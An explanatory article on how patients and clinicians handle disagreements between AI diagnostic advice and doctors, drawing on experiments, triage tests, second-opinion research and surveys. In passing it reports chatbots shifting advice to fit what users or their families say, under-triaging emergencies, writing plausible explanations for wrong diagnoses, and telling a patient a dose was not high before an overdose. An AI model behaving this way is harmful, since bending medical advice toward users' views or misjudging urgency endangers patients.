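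Training in AI use did not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions given to some of the physicians, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

If Xu's account is right, explanations should help lay people when they can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides an example using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered about 60% of them correctly. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read an LLM's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The group with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's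 correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, both the highest rates of any group.

The LSAT explanations helped people find errors and the skin explanations did not. This may be because a careful reader can find the faulty step in an LSAT argument using only the question, whereas judging a mole from a photograph requires already knowing how much an irregular border matters. But the two experiments also differed in other ways.

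In other studies, explanations have mostly made people follow the AI more without clearly helping them judge when to trust it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM explanations increased reliance on the AI but not accuracy. People who saw only the AI's predictions followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones, and more of them outperformed the AI than in the groups that read persuasive explanations.

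### Seeing the AI's answer first

The other half of Xu's participants saw the AI's answer with each photograph, before forming their own view. They answered, then reconsidered with the AI's answer hidden. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was on average 8.4 points higher than in the group that judged first. Among physicians who read LLM explanations, it was 19 points higher.

The evidence is too weak to support Columbia DBMI's statement that the order mattered almost as much as who was judging. None of these increases was statistically significant after adjustment for other differences between participants. Final accuracy was also about the same in either order, differing by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians.

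Among lay people who saw the AI's answer first, hiding it afterwards changed their accuracy by only 0.2 points. They may have had no opinion of their own to return to. The same could happen to a patient who asks a chatbot about a mole before thinking about it or seeing a doctor.

### Switching when the AI disagrees

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on how often people give up their own diagnosis when an AI contradicts it. The 81 participants, mostly under 35, each read descriptions of eight patients' symptoms. For each patient they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis, with two or three sentences linking it to the symptoms, and chose again.

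The researchers had written a recommendation for every option in advance. For each person, the voice confirmed four choices and contradicted four, picked at random, so its agreement was unrelated to whether a choice was correct. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed them. A human-like voice and a machine-like one had about the same effect, though people found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy.

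The 1.2% is unsurprising, because people have little reason to change an answer after hearing support for it. The 45.7% is more informative, and is close to the 45% estimated in Xu's experiment for correct advice with an LLM explanation. But every recommendation in the skin diagnosis experiment came with reasons, so it cannot show how many people would have switched without them. It also cannot show whether people switched more often when the advice was good, because the researchers, who were not medical professionals, did not judge which diagnoses were correct.

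Participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI confirmed their diagnosis and fell by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits an existing belief. However, the small average fall combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction became 0.36 points less confident. Those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the AI's diagnosis than they had been in their own, although the AI had disagreed with them at random.

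## Tests of who is right when AI and doctors differ

A client who follows an AI against a doctor's advice has misplaced their trust only if the doctor was right. In the skin experiment, researchers knew the correct diagnosis for every photograph. Most medical visits don't provide such a definite answer. A cough, for example, usually clears up whether or not the prescription was sensible, so recovery doesn't show that the advice was right. To compare AI with doctors on real patients, researchers ask other doctors to judge the advice or check it against a later diagnosis.

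### Disputed visits at a virtual clinic

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the US. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Each first spent about five minutes answering an AI's questions in a text chat. The AI combined the answers with the patient's medical record and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. The AI used a set of smaller models trained on medical records, rather than an LLM, along with rules based on clinical guidelines.

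The AI and the doctor disagreed in 199 visits (43%). Any difference in the type of diagnosis, the drug or its dose, the tests or the referrals counted as a disagreement. For each disputed visit and a sample of the others, at least two experienced physicians rated the AI's and the doctor's advice as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful.

The reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations and 67% of the doctors' as optimal, with scores weighted to represent all 461 visits. They rated 2.8% of the AI's and 4.6% of the doctors' as potentially harmful. In 111 of the disputed visits, the AI and the doctor received different scores and at least one gave advice rated inadequate or worse. The reviewers rated the AI better in 71 of these visits and the doctor better in 40. The table shows the main reasons, as shares of the 111 visits.

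| Mistake | Made by the doctor | Made by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted tests, or treated without them | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Departed from guidelines in other ways | 16.3% | Not listed |
| Omitted an in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| Overlooked risk factors or warning signs | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent the patient to emergency care needlessly | Not listed | 8.0% |
| Relied on an account that later changed | Not listed | 6.2% |
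| Made a wrong diagnosis | Not listed | 4.4% |

The doctors erred mostly by doing too little, while the AI's most common mistake was to recommend emergency care too readily. Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that the AI was better at spotting warning signs, but the difference in their table is only about five visits against three. The difference in omitted referrals, about 17 visits against seven, is more convincing.

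Several features of the study may have favoured the AI. The reviewers knew which advice came from the AI. K Health, which made the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. The reviewers also judged advice largely by whether it followed guidelines, which were partly built into the AI. They often disagreed, and 114 of the 199 disputed visits needed a third reviewer. Nobody followed up the patients to see how they fared.

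The AI also withheld its advice in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. The researchers excluded these visits. This is fair to a system designed to withhold advice, but it removes many of the cases in which a patient would most want to know whom to believe. The result may not apply to a chatbot that answers every question.

### Emergency records and difficult cases

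LLMs have also done well against doctors. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital to two experienced physicians and to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to Fortune (2026), two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI.

The medical reference service epocrates reports the results for 76 cases. At triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, the AI gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. The AI was at least as good at the later stages, but its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The task was entirely text-based, so the physicians could not use anything they might have noticed by looking at the patient.

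Microsoft reported a much wider gap in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the diagnosis the others favour. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) ("A top journal vindicates the 'AI doctor'"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the system solved about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who were allowed to look things up solved about 36%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the doctors were generalists and the test was a controlled simulation. In practice, a generalist could refer such a patient to a specialist.

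Published cases are also tidier than real ones, because their authors write them up after learning the diagnosis. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* and built a test from real emergency visits for chest pain. The model starts with what staff knew when the patient arrived and orders tests one at a time, receiving the patient's actual results. It then names a diagnosis, which another LLM compares with the one the hospital recorded at discharge.

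Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 visits. The best model was right only about half the time, although the researchers report that newer models can exceed physicians' accuracy. The models missed between 24% and 45% of the most urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and pulmonary embolisms. A more accurate model can miss more of these conditions than a less accurate one. The model with the highest diagnostic score missed 30% of them, while one with a slightly lower score missed 24.5%. The leading commercial models are stronger than the ones tested, so they may well miss fewer.

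All three tests measured diagnosis. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at managing treatment decisions. However, the Cedars-Sinai reviewers more often preferred the AI's overall plan, at least for common complaints.

### Accuracy in disputed cases

As the earlier calculation with two advisers showed, average accuracy does not determine how often each is right when they disagree. At triage in Boston, the AI was right in nine more of the 76 cases than the better physician. That lead could mean the AI was right in 12 of 15 disagreements (80%) or in 27 of 45 (60%).

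The Cedars-Sinai comparison directly measured disagreements between the AI and doctors, and the results differed greatly by medical complaint. The last column below shows the share of visits in which reviewers scored the AI higher, excluding ties.

| Symptoms | AI scored higher | Doctor scored higher | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 82% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% | 58% |
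| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% | 50% |
| All visits | 20.8% | 11.3% | 65% |

A patient with a suspected bladder infection would have had good reason to side with this AI, much more than a patient with a cough. Disputes about urinary symptoms may have been one-sided because the guidelines are specific, for example about when to order a urine culture. Only about 32 visits concerned vaginal symptoms, so the figures in that row are very uncertain.

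Reviewers also gave the AI and the doctor equal scores in at least a quarter of the disputed visits. Two different plans can both be reasonable, in which case the client loses nothing by choosing either.

Disputes can be far more one-sided than this. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians from junior residents to professors made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an image-reading AI. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were then right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time. So the AI was right in at least 76% of the disputes, and the clinicians' first diagnoses were right in at most 9%.

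It also matters whether the doctor has considered the AI's answer. In these figures, the AI was right at most 68% of the time when the clinicians rejected its answer and 96% of the time when they accepted it. So a doctor who has seen the AI's answer and still disagrees provides some evidence against it, even though these clinicians were usually wrong when they disagreed. At Cedars-Sinai, doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did. Some of the disputes there may have come from doctors who considered the suggestions and rejected them, and others from doctors who never looked.

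### What is lost when lay people use an LLM

In all these comparisons, the AI received well-organised information from a questionnaire, a hospital record or a written case. A client has to supply the information and interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults that tested how much difference this makes.

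Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the UK National Health Service site.

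| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the LLM users at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about as well at choosing the level of care.

The three LLMs named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time when given a whole scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user began by giving incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

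Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The participant sent to emergency care had described "the worst headache I've ever had", according to Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Bean told Riddle that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

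Even more information was lost after the LLM replied, because participants often left the relevant condition out of their final answers. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly more than if they had picked from the LLM's suggestions at random.

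The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than participants, who named 1.33 on average. Participants were also describing someone else's symptoms from a written account. Real patients can check how they feel when a chatbot asks a question, and have more reason to read its answer carefully.

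Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the difficulties real users have.

The three models, which participants used between August and October 2024, are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would benefit. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but the second depends more on whether people can tell which of the model's suggestions to take seriously.

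### Advice on how urgently to seek care

The Tel Aviv patient and his doctors disagreed about whether to test urgently, and judging urgency was also the weaker of the two skills when Bean's LLMs worked alone. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). It had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

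In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It also recommended a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

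OpenAI told Riddle that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy's prompt did require an answer of one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. To see how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not ChatGPT Health itself (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). The table shows how often the models under-triaged the emergencies.

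| How the case was written | Model chose a letter | Model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| A patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

OpenAI's objection is partly right, since the result depends heavily on the format, but the more natural format gave the worse score. Every free-form answer that counted as an error still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often the same day. Many also said when to go straight to the emergency department, for example if a home blood test showed a high reading, but the scoring counted only the main recommendation. Neither experiment let the patient report the reading and get a firmer answer, as they could in a real conversation.

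The correct answer was also less certain than the score implies. A physician who checked some of the free answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. This physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, although the sample was small and not chosen to be representative. If doctors disagree about the right level of care, whether a chatbot's advice counts as correct depends on which doctor judges it.

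Newer models still differ in how often they under-triage, or treat a problem as less urgent than it is. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three of them handled 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

A chatbot's advice can also change when a client repeats other people's opinions. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues sometimes added that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of these responses, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Telling a chatbot that a doctor has dismissed the problem might have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test this.

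### What the doctor and the chatbot each know

A doctor can examine the patient, and even on video can see things that a typed account leaves out. The Cedars-Sinai doctors corrected the AI after seeing a burst blood vessel in an eye or signs of thrush in a mouth. They also heard patients contradict their earlier answers, for instance about being short of breath.

A doctor may also have the patient's record, as the AI did in some of these tests. The Cedars-Sinai AI read it directly, and o1-preview read notes by hospital staff who had seen the patient. But a client at home often gives a chatbot only a description of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health can narrow this gap because it invites patients to connect their medical records, according to Medical Economics.

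AI advice is generally more accurate when the AI has more information. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added findings such as test results and vital signs to the cases, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement was in reassuring people who did not need a doctor. It underestimated the urgency of emergencies slightly more often with the findings, though this could be due to chance. In the asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

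The chatbot's advantages are time and breadth of knowledge. The Cedars-Sinai visits lasted 18 minutes on average, while a client can question a chatbot all evening. An LLM can also connect facts that a busy generalist might not. One of Microsoft's cases was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising and bleeding gums. MAI-DxO linked these symptoms to the patient's gastric bypass surgery and low fruit intake, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test. But an ordinary chatbot may fail to suggest a rare disease even if it can provide information about it. GPT-5 working alone on the same case focused on nerve problems and missed the diagnosis.

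Some disagreements arise because the AI and the doctor have different facts. One Cedars-Sinai patient mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only during the video visit, after the AI had made its recommendation. A client in that position can tell the chatbot the missing fact and see whether it still disagrees with the doctor.

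## Patients who bring a chatbot's answer to the consultation

Long before chatbots existed, patients who saw a second doctor sometimes had to choose between conflicting advice. Studies of second opinions show how often doctors with similar training disagree and what patients do when that happens. They provide a baseline for cases where the patient has also asked a chatbot.

### How often a second doctor changes the advice

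*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion on their own initiative. For general medical problems, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 13% to 15%.

The figures vary widely between fields. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* puts the rate of new diagnoses at about 10% in that field and 2% to 60% across specialties. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, cites changes to the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cancer cases. The table shows three groups for which the reviews report diagnosis and treatment separately.

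| Patients | Diagnosis changed | Treatment advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| US second-opinion programme, all specialties | 14.8% | 37.4% |
| Same programme, cancer and blood diseases | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| Dutch lung cancer patients | 9% | 37% |

In all three groups, the second doctor changed the treatment at least two and a half times as often as the diagnosis. Doctors seem to disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis.

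Second opinions often help, at least in cancer care, but patients can't assume that the later advice is better. None of the studies Greenfield and colleagues reviewed had a control group or assessors who were unaware of which patients had sought a second opinion. Some of the better evidence uses treatment guidelines as the standard. In a German study that Jahanzeb cites, 35% of first consultations about breast and gynaecological cancers did not comply with guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57% of cases.

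The second doctor may also know what the first one said and may leave minor disagreements unreported, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Medical Xpress (2011) describes an Israeli study in which researchers gave orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists hypothetical cases with no clear-cut answer. The orthopaedic surgeons were more likely to recommend a more interventional treatment if they knew the first doctor had done so. Jahanzeb also cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

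A chatbot has no professional reason to defend a doctor's diagnosis, but its answer isn't independent of that diagnosis if the patient types it in along with the symptoms, since chatbots tend to adjust to what users tell them.

### How patients choose between two doctors

Patients who seek a second opinion usually prefer it to the first. In an Israeli survey cited by Greenfield and colleagues, 91% did. Many patients who seek a second opinion are already unhappy with the first, so this doesn't show that people generally favour the latest advice. Among orthopaedic patients, for example, 38% to 40% doubted the first diagnosis or thought it was wrong. Some patients also preferred the second doctor's manner. In one study of cancer patients, 51% said the second doctor communicated better and 39% said the second doctor listened more.

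An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who gets which opinion. In *Contributions of Second Opinions, Outcome Forecasts, and Testimonials to Patient Decisions*, Hoffmann, Caro and colleagues (2014) asked 1,616 US adults aged 50 or over whether each of three imagined patients with arthritis should have a knee replacement. Each patient's surgeon either recommended the operation or presented it as an acceptable option and left the choice to the patient. In most cases participants could also hear from a second specialist, who either strongly recommended surgery or had substantial reservations.

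Participants recommended surgery in 57.5% of cases with no second opinion, 66.7% after a second opinion in favour and 32.4% after one with reservations. Reservations lowered that share by 25 percentage points, while an endorsement raised it by only nine. The effects of the first surgeon's recommendation and the specialist's endorsement were not statistically distinguishable.

However, the first surgeon in the experiment never advised against the operation, so the results don't show what happens when the first doctor urges caution and the second urges surgery. Participants were also advising an imagined patient, and might be more or less cautious about their own knees.

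People seem to attribute more medical authority to doctors who recommend active treatment than to those who advise waiting or doing nothing. *The Effect of Physicians' Treatment Recommendations on Their Epistemic Authority* (2015) reports this finding from 631 participants, who read about a patient visiting a surgeon, an orthopaedist or a dentist.

This is compatible with Hoffmann's result. A person may think the doctor who proposes an operation is more expert and still hesitate after another doctor warns against it, because an unnecessary operation is hard to undo. The cautious choice here was to have less medical care, while in the scan experiments it was to have more.

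Doctors giving second opinions can favour active treatment too. In a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, cited by Jahanzeb, 71% of the urologists' recommendations favoured surgery at the first opinion and 91% at the second. The increase included low-risk disease. A patient who consults several surgeons may receive repeated recommendations for surgery that partly reflect the surgeons' shared training.

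Much less is known about how real patients resolve conflicting advice. A German doctor interviewed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right". Doctors in that study also worried that conflicting advice could delay treatment and damage trust in the doctor who had first recommended surgery. Some of the men interviewed for *The evolution of uncertainty in second opinions about prostate cancer treatment* felt fully informed but did not know how to use the information to decide. Some felt abandoned, while others were comfortable choosing for themselves.

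Another response is to ask someone else. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed 24 people in Germany as they used ChatGPT or a symptom checker to decide how urgently an imagined patient needed care. Contradictory recommendations led participants to see the problem as more urgent and to choose a doctor's visit. Seeing a doctor is a sensible way to settle a conflict that arises before the consultation, but it helps less when the doctor is one of the two advisers.

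### When the chatbot agrees with the doctor

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, studied how people in China combine advice from AI with advice from health professionals. They interviewed 48 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice, then surveyed 546 people who had both done this and seen a health professional in the previous six months.

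Interviewees mostly turned to AI before seeing a doctor. They did so when they had symptoms that worried them but did not clearly need urgent care, when it was night, or when they could not easily get time off work. Some said the AI calmed them down, and others said it persuaded them to stop putting off a visit. Many went to the appointment with better questions.

Most of the patients said that using AI had strengthened their trust in doctors, or at least not weakened it, sometimes because the AI and the doctor agreed. One person with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but recent meals were the more likely cause according to both the AI and the doctor. The patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. Agreement is fairly good evidence for a diagnosis in a case like this, because the AI was not just affirming the patient's own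 theory.

Other interviewees used AI to understand what the doctor had said. Appointments were short and explanations were technical, but a chatbot could explain at length why the doctor had ordered a test or prescribed a drug. For some patients, this reduced their suspicion that the doctor was prescribing unnecessary treatment.

The survey tested whether the same pattern appeared in a larger group. Participants used a five-point scale to rate the quality of the AI's explanations, how closely its assessments matched their doctors' (which Ding and Wang call "diagnosis validation"), how much it helped them understand their doctors' reasoning ("diagnosis comprehension"), and how much they trusted doctors.

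People who rated the AI's quality one point higher reported 0.48 points more trust in doctors on average. Ding and Wang's model splits this figure into three parts:

$$0.25 + (0.69 \times 0.15) + (0.65 \times 0.20) \approx 0.48$$

The middle term is the part linked to agreement. People who rated the AI one point higher reported 0.69 points more agreement between it and their doctors, and each additional point of agreement went with 0.15 points more trust. The last term is calculated the same way for understanding. The remaining 0.25 is linked to neither agreement nor understanding.

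These associations are modest. Someone who agreed that the AI's assessments matched their doctors' (4 out of 5) would trust doctors only about 0.3 points more than someone who disagreed (2 out of 5), if their other answers were the same.

The associations may not be causal either. All the measures came from one questionnaire and correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.63. People who are positive about medical advice in general, or who tend to agree with survey statements, would produce a similar pattern. Causation could also run the other way, since patients who trust their doctor may be more likely to read an ambiguous AI answer as agreeing with the doctor. The model did not adjust for age, education or health. The AI consultation and the doctor's visit also did not have to concern the same illness, so a participant could have been thinking of an AI's advice about a rash and a doctor's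 advice about back pain.

The samples have limits too. The survey used a convenience sample from an online panel, and 43 of the 48 interviewees were 30 or younger. People who volunteer to talk about using AI for their health may also like it more than most people do.

Even if the link is causal, the extra trust may not be justified. A chatbot's agreement is a reason to trust a doctor more if the chatbot reached its view independently. But understanding the doctor's reasoning better is weaker evidence that the doctor is right, because a patient who asks a chatbot why a doctor prescribed a drug will probably get plausible reasons even if the prescription was a mistake, just as GPT-4V wrote plausible explanations for wrong skin diagnoses.

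### A tooth and a case of suspected shingles

The survey had no question about what happened when the AI and the doctor disagreed, so the evidence comes from the interviews. Most disagreements were minor, for example about which medicine to take or how much to spend. Patients usually responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor. Ding and Wang describe two cases of more substantial disagreement.

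In the first, a patient with recurrent periodontitis, a gum disease, had a flare-up of tooth pain late at night. No dentist was available, so the patient asked an AI, which suggested that irrigation (flushing the area with liquid) might relieve the pain and could be an alternative to medication or extraction. The next day the dentist recommended extraction. The patient was afraid of it and asked whether they could try irrigation first. The dentist agreed that irrigation could relieve the pain and did it.

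Ding and Wang see this as a negotiated decision. The dentist did not know about the patient's fear, and without the AI the patient would not have known of an alternative to ask for. The patient did not have to decide which adviser was right, because the dentist could judge whether the AI's suggestion was reasonable. The patient got a treatment that they preferred and the dentist found acceptable, but the story ends with the irrigation and does not establish whether it was better for the tooth.

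In the second case, the AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be due to shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended an additional breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause radiating pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient came to trust the first doctor less.

That loss of trust may be unfair. Shingles pain can begin before the rash, so the AI's suggestion was reasonable. But the patient had unexplained pain and no rash, so checking for breast disease was also reasonable, even though the examination found none. If the first doctor dismissed shingles without considering it, the patient had a better reason to lose confidence.

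The patient's trust in the first doctor fell only after a second doctor supported the AI's suggestion, and the patient continued to rely on doctors for confirmation and treatment. Ding and Wang conclude that AI generally supports medical authority while making trust in an individual doctor more conditional. But they found that substantial disagreements between AI and doctors were rare, so their mostly positive conclusion might not apply where disagreements are more common.

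### Patients who keep the chatbot secret

Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees did not tell their doctor they had used AI. They presented its suggestions as their own thoughts or as tentative questions. One explained, "I was worried he'd think I didn't trust him".

Patients who told their doctors they had consulted AI generally described a good response, with fuller explanations and more discussion. Ding and Wang suggest that patients expect more resistance than doctors show. That may be true, but patients probably choose whom to tell. If they mention AI mainly to doctors who seem open to it, the good responses are weak evidence of how other doctors would have reacted.

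Secrecy matters less if the patient still raises the AI's suggestion. A patient can ask "could this be shingles?" without saying where the idea came from, and the doctor can answer the question on its merits. But the doctor cannot find out what the patient told the chatbot, and so cannot notice if its answer depended on a missing or misleading detail.

*Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) includes a psychiatrist's account of a patient who described their symptoms to ChatGPT and received a different diagnosis from the one their own psychiatrist had given. The patient, angry and no longer able to trust the first psychiatrist, went to a second. According to the second psychiatrist, the first diagnosis was correct, and ChatGPT's was wrong because the patient had told it only about the symptoms they acknowledged.

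The problem is especially serious in psychiatry, where a patient may be unaware of a symptom that is obvious to others. A chatbot that relies entirely on the patient's account can't correct for this, even if it is accurate when given all the facts.

### How professionals react

Kim and colleagues surveyed members of South Korea's psychiatric association in late 2025 and analysed written answers from 311 of them. The psychiatrists described patients who checked their advice against a chatbot, asked for medication it had recommended or compared its replies with the therapist's. Trust sometimes grew when the chatbot and the psychiatrist agreed. In other cases, the chatbot made patients less confident in the diagnosis or less willing to continue treatment.

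Some of the accounts were positive. One psychiatrist had a patient who regularly discussed their concerns with an AI, brought a summary to appointments and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist was impressed by how efficiently this used their limited time. Another patient sought treatment because an AI advised it. But a third patient took an overdose after ChatGPT said that the dose of a medication was not high.

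The survey asked for memorable experiences, so it can't show how common these are, and it gives only the psychiatrists' side. The doctor was right in the Korean story of a disputed diagnosis, while the patient in the Chinese shingles story felt that the AI was right. Each kind of study is likely to collect the cases its participants found worth telling. In both stories, though, another doctor settled the matter.

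Experiments on other professions suggest that patients have some reason to worry about how a professional will react to a chatbot's answer. In *Offended by the algorithm*, Spassova and Palmeira (2026) studied advisers whose clients also consult AI. They ran four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 participants each, according to Setionago (2026) in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. Participants in the first experiment had real experience of giving advice, while those in the others were members of the public asked to imagine working in fields such as travel, finance or nutrition.

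In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined working for a travel agency and spending an hour helping a client plan a trip. The client then booked through another agent, a person for half the participants and an AI for the other half. A few months later, the client came back for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the earlier booking had gone to an AI.

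Both groups had lost the booking, so lost business alone cannot explain the difference. Spassova and Palmeira propose that advisers think AI is far inferior to them and feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. Advisers also rated clients who consulted AI as less competent and less warm than those who consulted another person. Advisers' motivation fell even when the client had used AI only for background information.

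Spassova recommends that, for now, clients not tell their advisers that they have consulted AI, especially early in the relationship. This may be reasonable when booking a holiday, but the case for it is weaker in medicine. None of the reported scenarios involved a doctor, most participants were only imagining being advisers, and a doctor who doesn't know about the chatbot can't correct what it got wrong. Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients that travel agents don't have to their customers, though a patient's use of a chatbot may still irritate them.

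*Advisers say clients are using AI tools to support advice* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 175 UK financial advisers. Of these, 63% said that clients were using AI tools in relation to their advice, but only 2% had lost business.

### How many people check with a doctor

Asking a chatbot about health is now common, at least in the United States. The health policy organisation KFF polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. According to SSRS, which describes the poll's methods, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, including 29% who had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health.

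PBS reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year. But about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. That is about 12% of all US adults.

Some of these people probably had minor problems and needed no doctor. In the KFF poll, 41% of users said they had wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (Medical Economics, 2026). Others could not realistically see a doctor. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said the cost of care was a major reason for turning to AI.

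Gallup and West Health asked more directly about skipped care in a larger survey. Gallup interviewed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, and a quarter used AI for health information (HealthDay, 2026). More than half of these users did so before or after seeing a doctor.

FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% had skipped a doctor's visit because of information from AI and 19% felt able to skip a medical test. The 14% is probably a share of AI users, though FOX 5 NY describes it as a share of everyone polled, which would mean that more than half of AI users had skipped a visit. Among users, 46% said AI made them more confident when asking questions or talking to a professional. If these figures are right, AI helps more people prepare to talk to a doctor than it persuades to skip a visit.

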